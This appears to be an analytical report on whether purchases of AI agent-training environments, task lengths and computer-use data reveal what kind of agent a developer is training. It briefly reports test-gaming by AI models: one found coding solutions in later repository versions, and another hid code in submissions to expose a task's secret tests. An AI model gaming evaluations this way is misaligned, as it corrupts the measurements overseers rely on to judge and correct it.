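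Partial credit also reduces the need for a floor. If two failed attempts score 0.4 and 0.6 on a rubric, the program can learn from the difference. Turing supplied checkpoints for this purpose, such as whether the agent had selected the right store.

Work to prevent reward hacking is ambiguous evidence of training, because models also cheat on tests. Barber and Denain mention models that found the solution to a coding task in later versions of the repository in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. Anyone who maintains a benchmark has to close such loopholes. The number of repairs might still help separate training from testing, but only if the inspector sees the correspondence after the sale as well as the order.

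*SWE-smith* is the best counterexample to treating parallel sandboxes as a sign of reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues had all the equipment for it, with containers, tests and 50,137 tasks, but used it to collect data for fine-tuning. Existing models, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks, and the team fine-tuned a smaller open model on 5,016 of the successful trajectories. That model solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a gain of 33.4 percentage points. An inspector could have correctly inferred from the equipment that somebody was training an agent, but not which method they were using.

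The purpose can also change after the purchase, so a developer could truthfully order a benchmark and later train on it. According to Harbor's *Motivation*, the makers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work in a computer's command line, were surprised to see people use it for reinforcement learning and for producing fine-tuning examples. Badertdinov and colleagues planned for more than one use from the start, offering their whole collection for training and setting aside 294 tasks as a benchmark.

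Vendors can't settle how a purchase is used, because they mostly don't know what happens after the sale. The vendor employee's ratio of 10 to 20 requests for reinforcement learning for every one for benchmarking would make reinforcement learning 91% to 95% of the two combined, but it leaves out fine-tuning. A founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier leaned towards fine-tuning, because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to run. A leading lab and a small one might therefore place the same order for different uses.

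Technical specifications may reveal less about a purchase's purpose as the industry adopts common standards. According to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026), the committee that now coordinates OpenEnv includes the vendors Mercor and Fleet AI. One aim of the standard is to let the same environment work in training, testing and live service. Its developers also plan an automatic measure of how much an environment contributes to a model's learning. An order that required a good result on that measure would be much stronger evidence of training than a request for containers.

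### A programmer's assistant or a programmer

Even if we knew for certain that a developer was training on a repository sandbox, that would not show what kind of product it was making. The typical *SWE-smith* bug involves about five lines of code. With the same container, issue and tests, a developer could train a model that suggests repairs in a code editor for a programmer to accept or reject, or one that works through a list of bugs overnight and sends the results straight to customers.

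Companies have good reason to use sandboxes even when they expect a person to stay in charge. Code suggestions that don't run waste the programmer's time, and running tests is the cheapest way to teach a model to avoid them. Barber and Denain count Cursor, which makes a code editor, among the companies building their own environments.

More realistic environments don't necessarily make it clearer whether a purchase is for training autonomous agents. Kourabi and Patel describe combining a code editor with a copy of the chat program Slack, through which a simulated colleague asks for a change halfway through the job. The model has more to do by itself there, but it also practices taking direction.

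### What each feature establishes

A buyer that orders a resettable sandbox without a verifier wants somebody or something to act in software where mistakes do no harm. That could be a model, a person recording demonstrations, or a salesperson demonstrating a product. A buyer might also order only the sandbox because it has its own verifier. A verifier without a sandbox is even weaker evidence of agent training, since buyers also use verifiers to check function-calling data and score answers to mathematics problems.

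When an order contains both a stateful sandbox and an automated verifier, the buyer can let a model act, score the result and repeat the process thousands of times unattended. For a monitor looking for any agent training, the combination is strong evidence that the buyer is at least working on an agent, and probably training one. Reinforcement learning in particular would be clearly the most likely use only with further evidence, such as a minimum pass rate set for the buyer's own model. For a monitor looking for a concealed breach, the combination adds little, because Turing's client would have ordered the same things even with nothing to hide.

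A monitor looking for long-horizon general agents would need to examine the tasks, because the simulated company could have the same container, ledger and type of verifier whether each of its 300 tasks would take a clerk twenty minutes or a week.

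## What does the length of the tasks reveal?

Twenty minutes and a week are amounts of a clerk's working time. A monitor could also measure a task by the number of actions a model takes, the number of tokens it produces (short pieces of text, often parts of words) or the time it spends running. The same order can look long by one of these measures and short by another.

### Four measures of one job

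Suppose the simulated company's ledger shows $4,310 more in the bank than the bank statement does, and the task is to find out why and correct the books. This would take a skilled clerk two working days. Somebody entered one receipt twice, booked a refund in the wrong month and used an old exchange rate. Each correction changes the remaining difference, so the clerk can't tell at the start how many errors there are.

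The figures below are invented. They compare a model that can query the ledger directly with one that has to click through the accounting program's screens.

| Measure | Model with database queries | Model with screen and mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled person's working time | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Actions | 90 | 2,500 |
| Tokens produced | 200,000 | 1.5 million |
| Running time | 35 minutes | 7 hours |

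Only the clerk's time stays the same, because it doesn't depend on the model or its tools. Faster chips would cut the running time without changing the other figures, while a model that reasons longer before each action would produce more tokens. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They take fewer actions because they look up less and often write a program in one go.

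The clerk's time is also the easiest measure for a vendor to read from an order. The buyer may ask for "jobs that take an accountant two days", and the vendor has to pay somebody to write the tasks and usually to solve a few. For actions and running time, the order may contain only limits, such as a maximum number of tool calls or the time limit in a task's configuration file. A generous limit shows what the buyer will allow, which may be far more than the model uses. A vendor that hosts the sandboxes could log every action, but it still wouldn't see the tokens the model uses to reason between actions.

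But a vendor can easily inflate the clerk's time by putting 48 twenty-minute jobs in one folder and calling the result a sixteen-hour task. METR's definition of length excludes this. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. The bank discrepancy would be harder to divide. To find out whether a buyer has ordered long tasks or bundles of short ones, a monitor would have to read some of the tasks and check whether the later steps depend on the earlier ones.

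### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has made human working time the usual measure of tasks for AI agents. It pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or four hours, whereas the ordinary average would be five. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or the times from quality checks.

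An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, normally six times each, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. With human time on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's *50% time horizon*, the value of *t* at which its chance of success is one half. A model with a four-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person four hours, though each attempt might take the model only twenty minutes.

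METR's professionals get the same instructions as the model and know nothing else about the project, so a four-hour task on this scale takes a competent newcomer four hours. A vendor might label the same task "two hours" if it asked an experienced employee of the company in question.

Horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest one METR had measured as of January 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take that estimate literally because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long those would take humans.

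In November METR published a new round of evaluations, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. According to Cotra, it doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025.

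The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, but the collection still had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours with that collection are unreliable, and the November round added longer tasks. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run with the same basic agent software. In one case it hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Its horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

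### What a four-hour threshold would catch

If a regulator had told vendors in January 2026 to report every order for tasks over four hours, the threshold would have been just short of the longest measured horizon, and the rule might have identified the few developers at the frontier. By November the horizon of the best public models was about ten times the threshold. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the regulator would have to raise the threshold tenfold each year to keep pace.

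Developers of ordinary coding products now have reason to order long tasks because their models can already complete most short ones. As a rough illustration, suppose a model has a 40-hour horizon and is equally likely to go wrong in each hour's worth of work. It would complete a four-hour task with probability 0.5^(4/40), or about 93% of the time, and a 21-hour task about 70% of the time. A buyer who discarded tasks at a 70% pass rate, as one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested, would have little use for anything shorter than 21 hours. Real tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, so the buyer would still find some four-hour tasks useful, but it would probably look for longer ones.

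How useful the threshold is depends on its purpose. If a legislature decided that nobody may train a model on tasks over four hours, the rule would work as written, but it would also cover most leading makers of coding agents. The threshold would fail as a way to spot an unusual developer, because so many ordinary ones would exceed it.

A moving threshold, such as twice the longest horizon of any product on sale, would raise fewer alarms. It would also let every developer train longer and longer agents as long as they all advanced at roughly the same pace, which defeats the purpose of a restriction on autonomy. Comparing the tasks with the buyer's own products would make more sense. An order for week-long programming tasks is unsurprising from a company that sells a coding agent, but would need an explanation from one that sells only a question-answering service.

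Any of these rules would also depend on someone timing the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to see how much the human timings affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

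If a vendor's timings were wrong by the same factor, a task labelled "four hours" could take from about an hour and three-quarters to more than nine hours. An honest buyer could easily cross the threshold by mistake. That would be serious under a law like the Sanders and Casar bill, whose criminal penalties, Reason reports, cover reckless as well as intentional violations. A dishonest buyer could ask the vendor to split an eight-hour job into three parts, each with its own starting state and verifier, then rejoin them later.

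Where the task-length cutoff is set also affects how well it indicates difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from three-minute to thirty-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A monitor would learn little from a buyer's move from five-minute software tasks to twenty-minute ones. A move from half an hour to four hours would be a better sign that the buyer wanted a more capable agent.

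Ramez Naam thinks these charts greatly exaggerate what models can do in real jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside the companies. For the start of September, Naam reconstructs a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

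The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a general index of model ability instead of measuring it directly. Still, METR agrees about the direction. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and it has found that agents do worse on messier work and when people judge the results as a whole.

Tasks that a developer buys for reinforcement learning are much more like METR's tasks than like ordinary office work, because they also need clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's horizons are therefore the better guide to which tasks a developer would want to buy. But Naam's comparison is a reason for caution about inferring the finished product's autonomy from the length of those tasks. A model could pass week-long purchased tasks and still be unable to do half an hour of a real clerk's work reliably.

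### Price as a stand-in for length

A monitor who could see an invoice but not the tasks might try to judge their length from the price. Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, but Barber and Denain heard of rare prices of $20,000 for especially complex software engineering. Their interviewees also saw growing interest in longer tasks, which presumably cost more. Designing a task, working through it and checking that the verifier accepts good solutions and rejects bad ones all take longer for a two-day job than for a twenty-minute one.

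But price also rises with wages and difficulty. Suppose the vendor pays one person to work through each task before delivery. A forty-hour clerical job at $25 an hour costs $1,000, and so does a two-hour tax problem for a lawyer who charges $500 an hour. A short task can also need weeks of engineering if its verifier is hard to get right.

Contract terms can have as large an effect. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A $400 task would then cost $1,600 to $2,000 if the buyer wanted to keep it from competitors. That would move it from near the bottom of the usual price range to the top, with no change in its length. Automation, by contrast, lowers prices. The tasks in *SWE-smith*, for example, cost less than three cents each to make.

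Computing costs follow length more closely, at least when the measure is tokens. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated for the company Mechanize that a developer would soon spend $2,400 on computing for each task. The calculation assumes that an attempt produces 500,000 tokens, that tokens cost $15 per million, and that the developer makes 64 attempts per training run:

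500,000 × 64 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480 per run

If the developer uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400.

Barber and Denain cite the $2,400 as what developers spend, but it was a forecast made in August 2025 for about a year later. At the time, Mechanize was seeing about 100,000 tokens per attempt on frontier tasks, which gives $480 over the five runs. Attempts on SWE-bench Verified, the older coding benchmark, used about 20,000 tokens, which gives $96. With eight attempts per task, as in Hugging Face's guide, the forecast falls to $300. The $15 was the price customers paid for output from Grok 4. It reflects what the developer could have earned by selling the computing power, which is probably more than the cost of running the chips.

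Erdil and colleagues conclude that developers should pay a few thousand dollars per task, because training on a poor task would waste computing power. Mechanize builds such environments, so this is also an argument for buying its products. The reasoning is sensible up to a point, since a developer shouldn't save $500 on a task only to waste $2,400 training on it. If buyers follow it, prices will tend to rise with the number of tokens a task consumes, and price will become a somewhat better guide to length. A monitor would have good reason to ask what is in a $20,000 task, but would learn almost nothing from a $1,000 price about whether a task lasts an hour or a week.

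### Training on short tasks

A developer might also build a long-horizon agent without ordering any long tasks. Suppose that a job has *n* steps, that the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another. If any mistake ruins the job, the model completes it with probability *p*^*n*. The length it completes half the time is the *n* for which *p*^*n* = 0.5:

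n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Success on a 15-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 21% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 86% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 98.5% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99.9% |

If one of the twenty-minute office tasks takes 15 steps, a model whose success rate per step improves from 99% to 99.9% goes from completing the task 86% of the time to 98.5%. That looks like a final refinement to a nearly finished product, but by the same arithmetic, the jobs the model can complete half the time become ten times as long.

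Training on short tasks would become inefficient. At a 98.5% success rate, more than a third of groups of 64 attempts would contain no failures, so the model would learn nothing from them, and most of the other groups would contain only one or two failures. This is a good commercial reason to buy longer tasks, but a developer that wanted to avoid attention might accept the waste.

Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same formula and test how well models carry out many simple steps. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and no plan, so any failure was in execution. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller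 ones were almost perfect on a single turn, so long tests revealed large differences that short tests missed.

In the experiment, accuracy per turn also fell as the turns went by, which showed that the steps weren't independent. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes a model's history contained, the more it went on to make. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but models trained to reason at length before answering mostly didn't have the problem. They could also handle far more steps in a single turn, over 1,000 in GPT-5's case.

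Sinha and colleagues compared existing models, so their results don't show that buying short tasks is enough to produce a long-horizon agent. Motwani and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *h1*. They chained simple school mathematics problems together so that each answer fed into the next, rewarded the model only for the final answer, and made the chains longer as training went on. The model's accuracy on harder competition problems rose to as much as about twice its earlier level. An invoice for the original material would have listed only short, easy problems. However, the method might work less well for office software, where tasks involve actions such as sending letters to suppliers or changing a ledger.

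METR's data give stronger reasons to doubt the simple formula. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third and failed every time on another third. If it had a 50% chance of passing each attempt at every task of that length, it would pass all six attempts on only one task in 64, and fail all six just as rarely. GPT-5 evidently lacked something that particular tasks required, and making fewer mistakes on easy steps wouldn't necessarily have supplied it. A buyer may need long tasks because they require skills that short ones don't, such as revising a plan after discovering that a day's work rests on a mistake.

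Fithian's flat stretch doesn't fit the formula either. If mistakes came at a constant rate per minute of human work, a model that completed 95% of two-minute tasks would complete only 46% of thirty-minute ones. But in Fithian's analysis, tasks of these two lengths are almost equally difficult.

The formula can also underestimate how long a task an agent can complete, because agents can fix their own mistakes. A model that gets 1% of steps wrong but fixes nine in ten of them has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so it has a 50% chance of completing a task of 693 steps instead of 69. A developer could teach error correction with short tasks, for example by giving the model a ledger that already contains a wrong entry.

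An order with no long tasks is therefore poor evidence that a developer isn't training a long-horizon agent, especially if all the tasks share one environment. The 300 office tasks add up to 100 hours of a clerk's time. After delivery, the buyer could run them one after another without resetting the simulated company, so that a wrong tax rate on Monday would spoil the accounts on Friday. The buyer would have to adapt the verifiers to a ledger that earlier tasks had changed, but it could do that in-house, and the vendor would still have a record of 300 tasks of twenty minutes each.

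## What do computer-use recordings and copied applications reveal?

In the bank-discrepancy example, a model took far longer to click through the accounting program than to query the ledger. Developers accept the slower method because some business software has no programming interface (API) through which other programs can send it requests. A model can operate such software only by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard, which the industry calls *computer use*. To teach a model this skill, a developer can buy recordings of computer use, copies of websites and applications for the model to practise on, or both.

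### Two steps of a recording

A *computer-use trace* is a trajectory of screen images with the clicks and keystrokes made on them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, print one in which a model installs an extension, a small add-on for the Chrome browser, from a folder on the desktop. It begins like this:

| Field | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Install the extension | Install the extension |
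| Screen image | Chrome's start page | The same page with a menu open |
| Reason | The corner menu should lead to the extension settings | The menu has an "Extensions" item |
| Action in words | Click the three-dot menu | Click "Extensions" |
| Command | Click at x = 0.988, y = 0.081 | Click at x = 0.867, y = 0.406 |

The coordinates are fractions of the screen's width and height, so the first click lands near the top right corner. The second image shows what that click did, like the returned value in a tool-use record. At the fourth step, the model goes to Chrome's online store by mistake and reaches a sign-in page. It presses the back button and has found the right settings again by the tenth step.

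### How people recorded AgentNet

The same researchers built AgentNet, a public collection of 22,625 tasks recorded by people, about 12,000 on Windows and 5,000 each on macOS and Ubuntu, a version of Linux. A program running in the background on each person's own computer captured screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, a structured description of the buttons and text on a screen. People chose what to do from a list of about 200 applications and websites. The researchers asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected any with fewer than five.

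A raw recording can contain thousands of mouse movements and key presses. Software merged these into an average of 18.6 actions per task and matched each action with an image. For clicks, it used an image from before the mouse began to move, because in a later image the pointer might already be on the right button, and the model would learn to click wherever the pointer was.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not the people who made the recordings, wrote the reasons afterward by comparing the screen before and after each action. It also marked mistaken steps, which the researchers excluded from training, and could explain in the next step how to recover. These additions seem to have mattered a great deal, since fine-tuning on images and actions alone produced a model that solved only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, the standard desktop benchmark.

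The largest OpenCUA model solved 45.0% of a corrected version of OSWorld, compared with 5.0% for an ordinary model of the same family and size. The gain did not come from AgentNet alone, because the training mixture also included general text, labelled screenshots and further recordings. In a narrower comparison with a smaller model, expanding the training data from 7,000 Ubuntu recordings to 27,000 recordings from Ubuntu, Windows and macOS raised the score from 9.8% to 18.5%. Most of the added recordings came from Windows and macOS, although the test runs on Ubuntu.

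The collection cost about $32,000, or $1.40 a task. The usual price Barber and Denain heard for a reinforcement-learning task is at least 140 times as high. A monitor who looked only at large invoices could easily miss an order for recordings.

### What models can do on a real desktop

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop. The desktop runs in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which a program can restore from a saved snapshot. Before each task, a script opens the right files and windows. The model receives screenshots, and sometimes the accessibility tree, and sends back mouse and keyboard commands.

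When the model stops, a script inspects the final state of the machine. For one task, the script checks whether Amazon's cookies are gone from the browser. The model can complete the task by any method, whereas on earlier benchmarks built on recordings, it could lose marks for solving a task differently from the person who recorded it. In 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model completed 12%.

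By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had scored 85.0% on the corrected version, according to a table in R&D World (2026). Those tasks take a person a median of about two minutes, while the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take a median of about 1.6 hours. In one of the longer tasks, the model files an expense claim by finding the right amount among messy receipts, tracing the order through copies of an email service and a bank, and responding to a message that arrives halfway through. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the short tasks and fully completed 20.6% of the long ones.

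OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model released in September scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes per task. This probably isn't comparable with the 20.6%. According to Steel.dev's leaderboard, *OSWorld 2.0*, the benchmark has two scores, one for full completion and one that gives credit for each checkpoint reached. OpenAI's figure for its previous model was the second kind, on which Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%. Progress since June has still been fast, and OpenAI advertises further improvements in computer use in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November.

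*CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) contains the newest large open collection. It puts nine public datasets into one format, for a total of 1.26 million samples, and adds 82,000 samples from successful attempts by GPT-5.5 and two open models. Fine-tuning a small model on 5,000 of the GPT-5.5 samples raised its desktop score from 22.6% to 44.8%.

The researchers also tested 15 models. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the best open models, scored 59.2% on OSWorld but only 2.4% on a revised edition of the long benchmark, where Claude Opus 5 scored 63.1%. Being able to operate a computer evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can finish a long task, so buying short recordings is poor evidence that a buyer is training a long-horizon agent.

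### Copied websites

A recording shows a model one way to do a task, but learning by trial and error requires software that responds to the model's clicks. Kourabi and Patel describe vendors that hire developers overseas to rebuild the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats, then sell the copies to AI labs as "UI gyms". The copies imitate what a customer can see and do, including the menus, filters, forms and checkout, but the restaurants and prices are invented.

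The tasks come separately from the copied application. For a copy of Airbnb, Barber and Denain give the example of finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, with a program to check the answer. In a copied spreadsheet application, the model might have to make a pivot table of revenue by region, which a checking program compares with a reference solution.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build 94 imitation web applications for *CUA-Gym*. One agent studied the original and planned the copy, another programmed it, and a third clicked every control and reported any faults. Each copy has a hidden control channel that lets a program load a starting state, read the current state or reset it. The imitation mail service, for example, can open with an empty inbox, a few urgent threads about a project or a huge backlog, and each starting state allows different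 tasks.

Trainers can't restore live websites to an earlier state. The sites also require logins, limit the number of requests and change their layouts without notice. Some companies object to agents. Amazon blocks most of them and has sued Perplexity over its shopping agent. A developer that made 64 attempts at ordering dinner on the real DoorDash might also have to pay for every order.

### What the copies cost

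Kourabi and Patel put the price of a copied website at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds for ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks in a browser. At that price, 300 sites would cost $6 million. A more faithful copy of a complex product costs much more. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for something like Slack. The evidence for both figures is thin, because Barber and Denain repeat the $20,000 from Kourabi and Patel without confirming it, and the Slack figure comes from one person.

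A copied website may cost less than the tasks ordered with it. At the usual prices, a hundred tasks for a $20,000 website would cost $20,000 to $200,000. A low price can also mean a bad copy. A researcher at one lab complained to Barber and Denain about vendors who use AI to write buggy websites that are useless for training.

An order for hundreds of different websites can have an ordinary technical reason. In the CUA-Gym experiments, increasing the number of environments from 10 to 80 brought improvements that more practice in the same ones couldn't match. Training on the full mixture of copied websites and desktop programs raised a smaller model's score on the corrected OSWorld from 54.5% to 62.1%, and a larger one's from 62.2% to 72.6%.

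### Why these purchases point to an agent

A plain function-calling product needs function names and parameters, not button positions or a copy of DoorDash with a working checkout. An order for multi-step recordings or copied applications is therefore good evidence for a monitor looking for any agent training, and is less likely to have another explanation than an order for containers or unit tests.

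Buying computer-use recordings is also modest evidence that a developer wants a general agent. A model that works through APIs can use only the software that somebody has connected to it. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI presents computer use as a way around building a separate connection for every application. This would appeal to a developer that wanted one agent to do many kinds of office work, especially if its customers used old software.

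The monitor would first have to check that the order contains sequences of actions, because much of what vendors could call computer-use data consists of single screenshots, each labelled with a phrase such as "the Save button" and the button's position. These samples teach *grounding*, the ability to find things on a screen. In the OpenCUA tests, an ordinary Qwen model with 32 billion parameters was at least as good at grounding as two of the smaller OpenCUA models, but it solved only about 4% of the corrected OSWorld tasks, while one of those two solved 23%. An order for a million labelled screenshots could therefore be much weaker evidence of agent training than an order for 5,000 complete recordings.

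### How the feature misleads

Several ordinary products also need complete recordings and copied applications. Suppose an insurer wants a model to copy claims from emails into a twenty-year-old program with no API. The model is a very narrow agent that fills in the same twelve fields each time, but its developer still needs a copy of the program and perhaps a few hundred recordings.

Software testing requires more variety. A testing company might want a model that tries every button in a customer's web shop and reports the broken ones. The third agent in the CUA-Gym pipeline did similar testing on the imitation sites. Site copies with deliberate faults would be excellent for training such a model, and on an invoice they would look much like copies for training a shopping agent.

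Accessibility products are the hardest to separate from general agents. Xie and colleagues list accessibility among the benefits they hope computer-use models will bring. Someone who can't use a mouse might say "open the second attachment", then "scroll down", then "reply to her". The assistant has to work in every program its user has, so its developer could reasonably order copies of hundreds of applications. The number of copies therefore wouldn't distinguish this assistant from a general agent, though it would distinguish the insurer's form-filler.

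The goals attached to the recordings would help more. If they are mostly single commands, like the ones above, a person decides each step. A goal such as "install this extension" or "file this expense claim" leaves the steps to the model. Even goals like these don't clearly separate the two kinds of purchase, because many people who struggle with a mouse would be glad to have software file the whole expense claim for them.

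Companies also sell general computer-use agents openly. OpenAI promotes Astra for filling in online forms, updating customer records and checking that websites work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model can "zip through spreadsheets" (Fortune, 2026). Buying material to build a similar product is therefore not, by itself, a sign of a concealed breach.

### What the feature misses

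An agent can be highly autonomous without using a graphical interface. A coding agent can read files, edit them and run tests from a command line, and a bookkeeping agent can query the ledger directly. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that some of the growing demand for office tasks involves APIs rather than computer use. A developer could train either kind of agent to work for days without buying any screenshots.

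Many newer agents combine mouse actions with typed commands. The agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses both for OSWorld 2.0 tasks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists two other recent benchmarks that combine them, Agents' Last Exam and WeaveBench. A developer could buy command-line tasks for most of the training and get the screen skills elsewhere.

Even when a developer buys computer-use recordings, the purchase records may not show it. The CUA-Lite format represents a click as a tool call to a function named `computer`, with the position as a parameter. A vendor could therefore truthfully describe 5,000 desktop recordings as "tool-use data with images", and a monitor who sorted invoices by description would group them with the 50,000 function calls.

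A developer doesn't have to buy anything, either. AgentNet is free, and so is the CUA-Lite collection, which includes 10,910 of the CUA-Gym tasks. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes another pipeline that generated more than 24,000 automatically scored tasks, and its data are also public. A developer with a good coding model can use it to build new imitation sites, as the CUA-Gym researchers did. Kourabi and Patel point out that Google doesn't need to copy Docs, Sheets and Maps because it owns them.

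A monitor can also miss purchases made before monitoring began. According to Kourabi and Patel, labs buy a copied website once and reuse it for later models. If a developer bought 300 sites in 2025, it could train two more generations of agents on them after a monitor started reading invoices in 2027, and the monitor would see no orders for those sites.

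## Who already buys agent-training environments, and why?

An order for copied websites or long office tasks is only alarming if law-abiding developers rarely place similar orders. Reporters and analysts have named many of the buyers, though mostly by citing unnamed insiders. Developers' own training reports are stronger evidence, but they show what a developer trained on, which it may have built itself or found for free rather than bought.

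### The large American labs

Anthropic is the best-known buyer. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Kourabi and Patel think it works with more than a dozen vendors. They say it is often a new vendor's first customer, offering an exclusive contract and sometimes advice on building environments.

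These accounts are hard to reconcile. To spend $1 billion a year, Anthropic would need about 25 contracts, each worth just under $10 million a quarter, the top of the usual range. It may have given a few large vendors much bigger contracts, or spent less than it discussed. Either way, the demand comes from its products. Anthropic sells a coding agent, and code is still central to its buying, although computer use is a high priority and biology is a growing area.

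OpenAI buys from fewer vendors but, in Kourabi and Patel's estimate, spends more on data overall because it has more projects under way. These include ChatGPT Agent, which used copied websites, and a model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after training on large amounts of mathematics and code. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams decide what to buy, and they have mostly wanted environments for coding and computer use, especially machine-learning tasks. An inspector enforcing the Sanders and Casar bill would be most interested in the machine-learning tasks because they bear on automating AI research.

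Labs keep their orders secret even when they have nothing to hide from a regulator. Scale AI was one of the largest data contractors until Meta mostly absorbed it. Several labs then stopped using Scale because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were ordering.

The totals for these companies are rough. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, puts each leading lab's spending on data annotation at roughly $1 billion a year, about the size of the environment budget Anthropic had discussed. Many annotation companies also sell environments, so adding the two figures might count some of the money twice.

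### What the training reports list

*DeepSeek-V3.2* is unusually specific. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek lists the agent tasks it used to train an open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and run:

| Type of task | Number | Share | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | 59% | Models wrote questions about obscure subjects, for use with real search tools |
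| Coding | 24,667 | 29% | Reported bugs and their fixes on the code-hosting site GitHub |
| Calculation with code | 5,908 | 7% | Existing problems in mathematics, logic and data science |
| General agent work | 4,417 | 5% | An AI agent invented the data, tools, tasks and verifiers |

Buying these 85,267 tasks at the usual prices would have cost $17 million to $170 million, but DeepSeek made them with its own automated pipelines. For the coding tasks, it mined millions of GitHub records and filtered them by running tests, much as Badertdinov and colleagues did.

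For the general tasks, an agent filled a database with information from the internet, wrote tools for it, and proposed an easy task with a solution and a verifier. It then made the task harder step by step. In one example, the model plans a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, with a meal budget that shrinks as the price of the second night's hotel rises. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, a minimum pass rate that no vendor would have seen.

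Search tasks make it harder to tell who is building an agent. A model that runs dozens of searches and chooses each one itself is an agent by the usual definition, but the user may see only a well-researched answer. Even a company that sells only question answering has a good reason to train on such tasks.

DeepSeek's newer reports describe the same approach on a larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) treats agent work as a standard subject alongside mathematics and coding. DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each subject, then combined them. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), employees and outside partners used the latest model in their daily work and voluntarily sent back records of that use. DeepSeek built imitations of the business software in those records and designed tasks around the model's failures. Training required millions of sandboxes running at once. A monitor looking for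 purchases might find only an agreement to share usage data.

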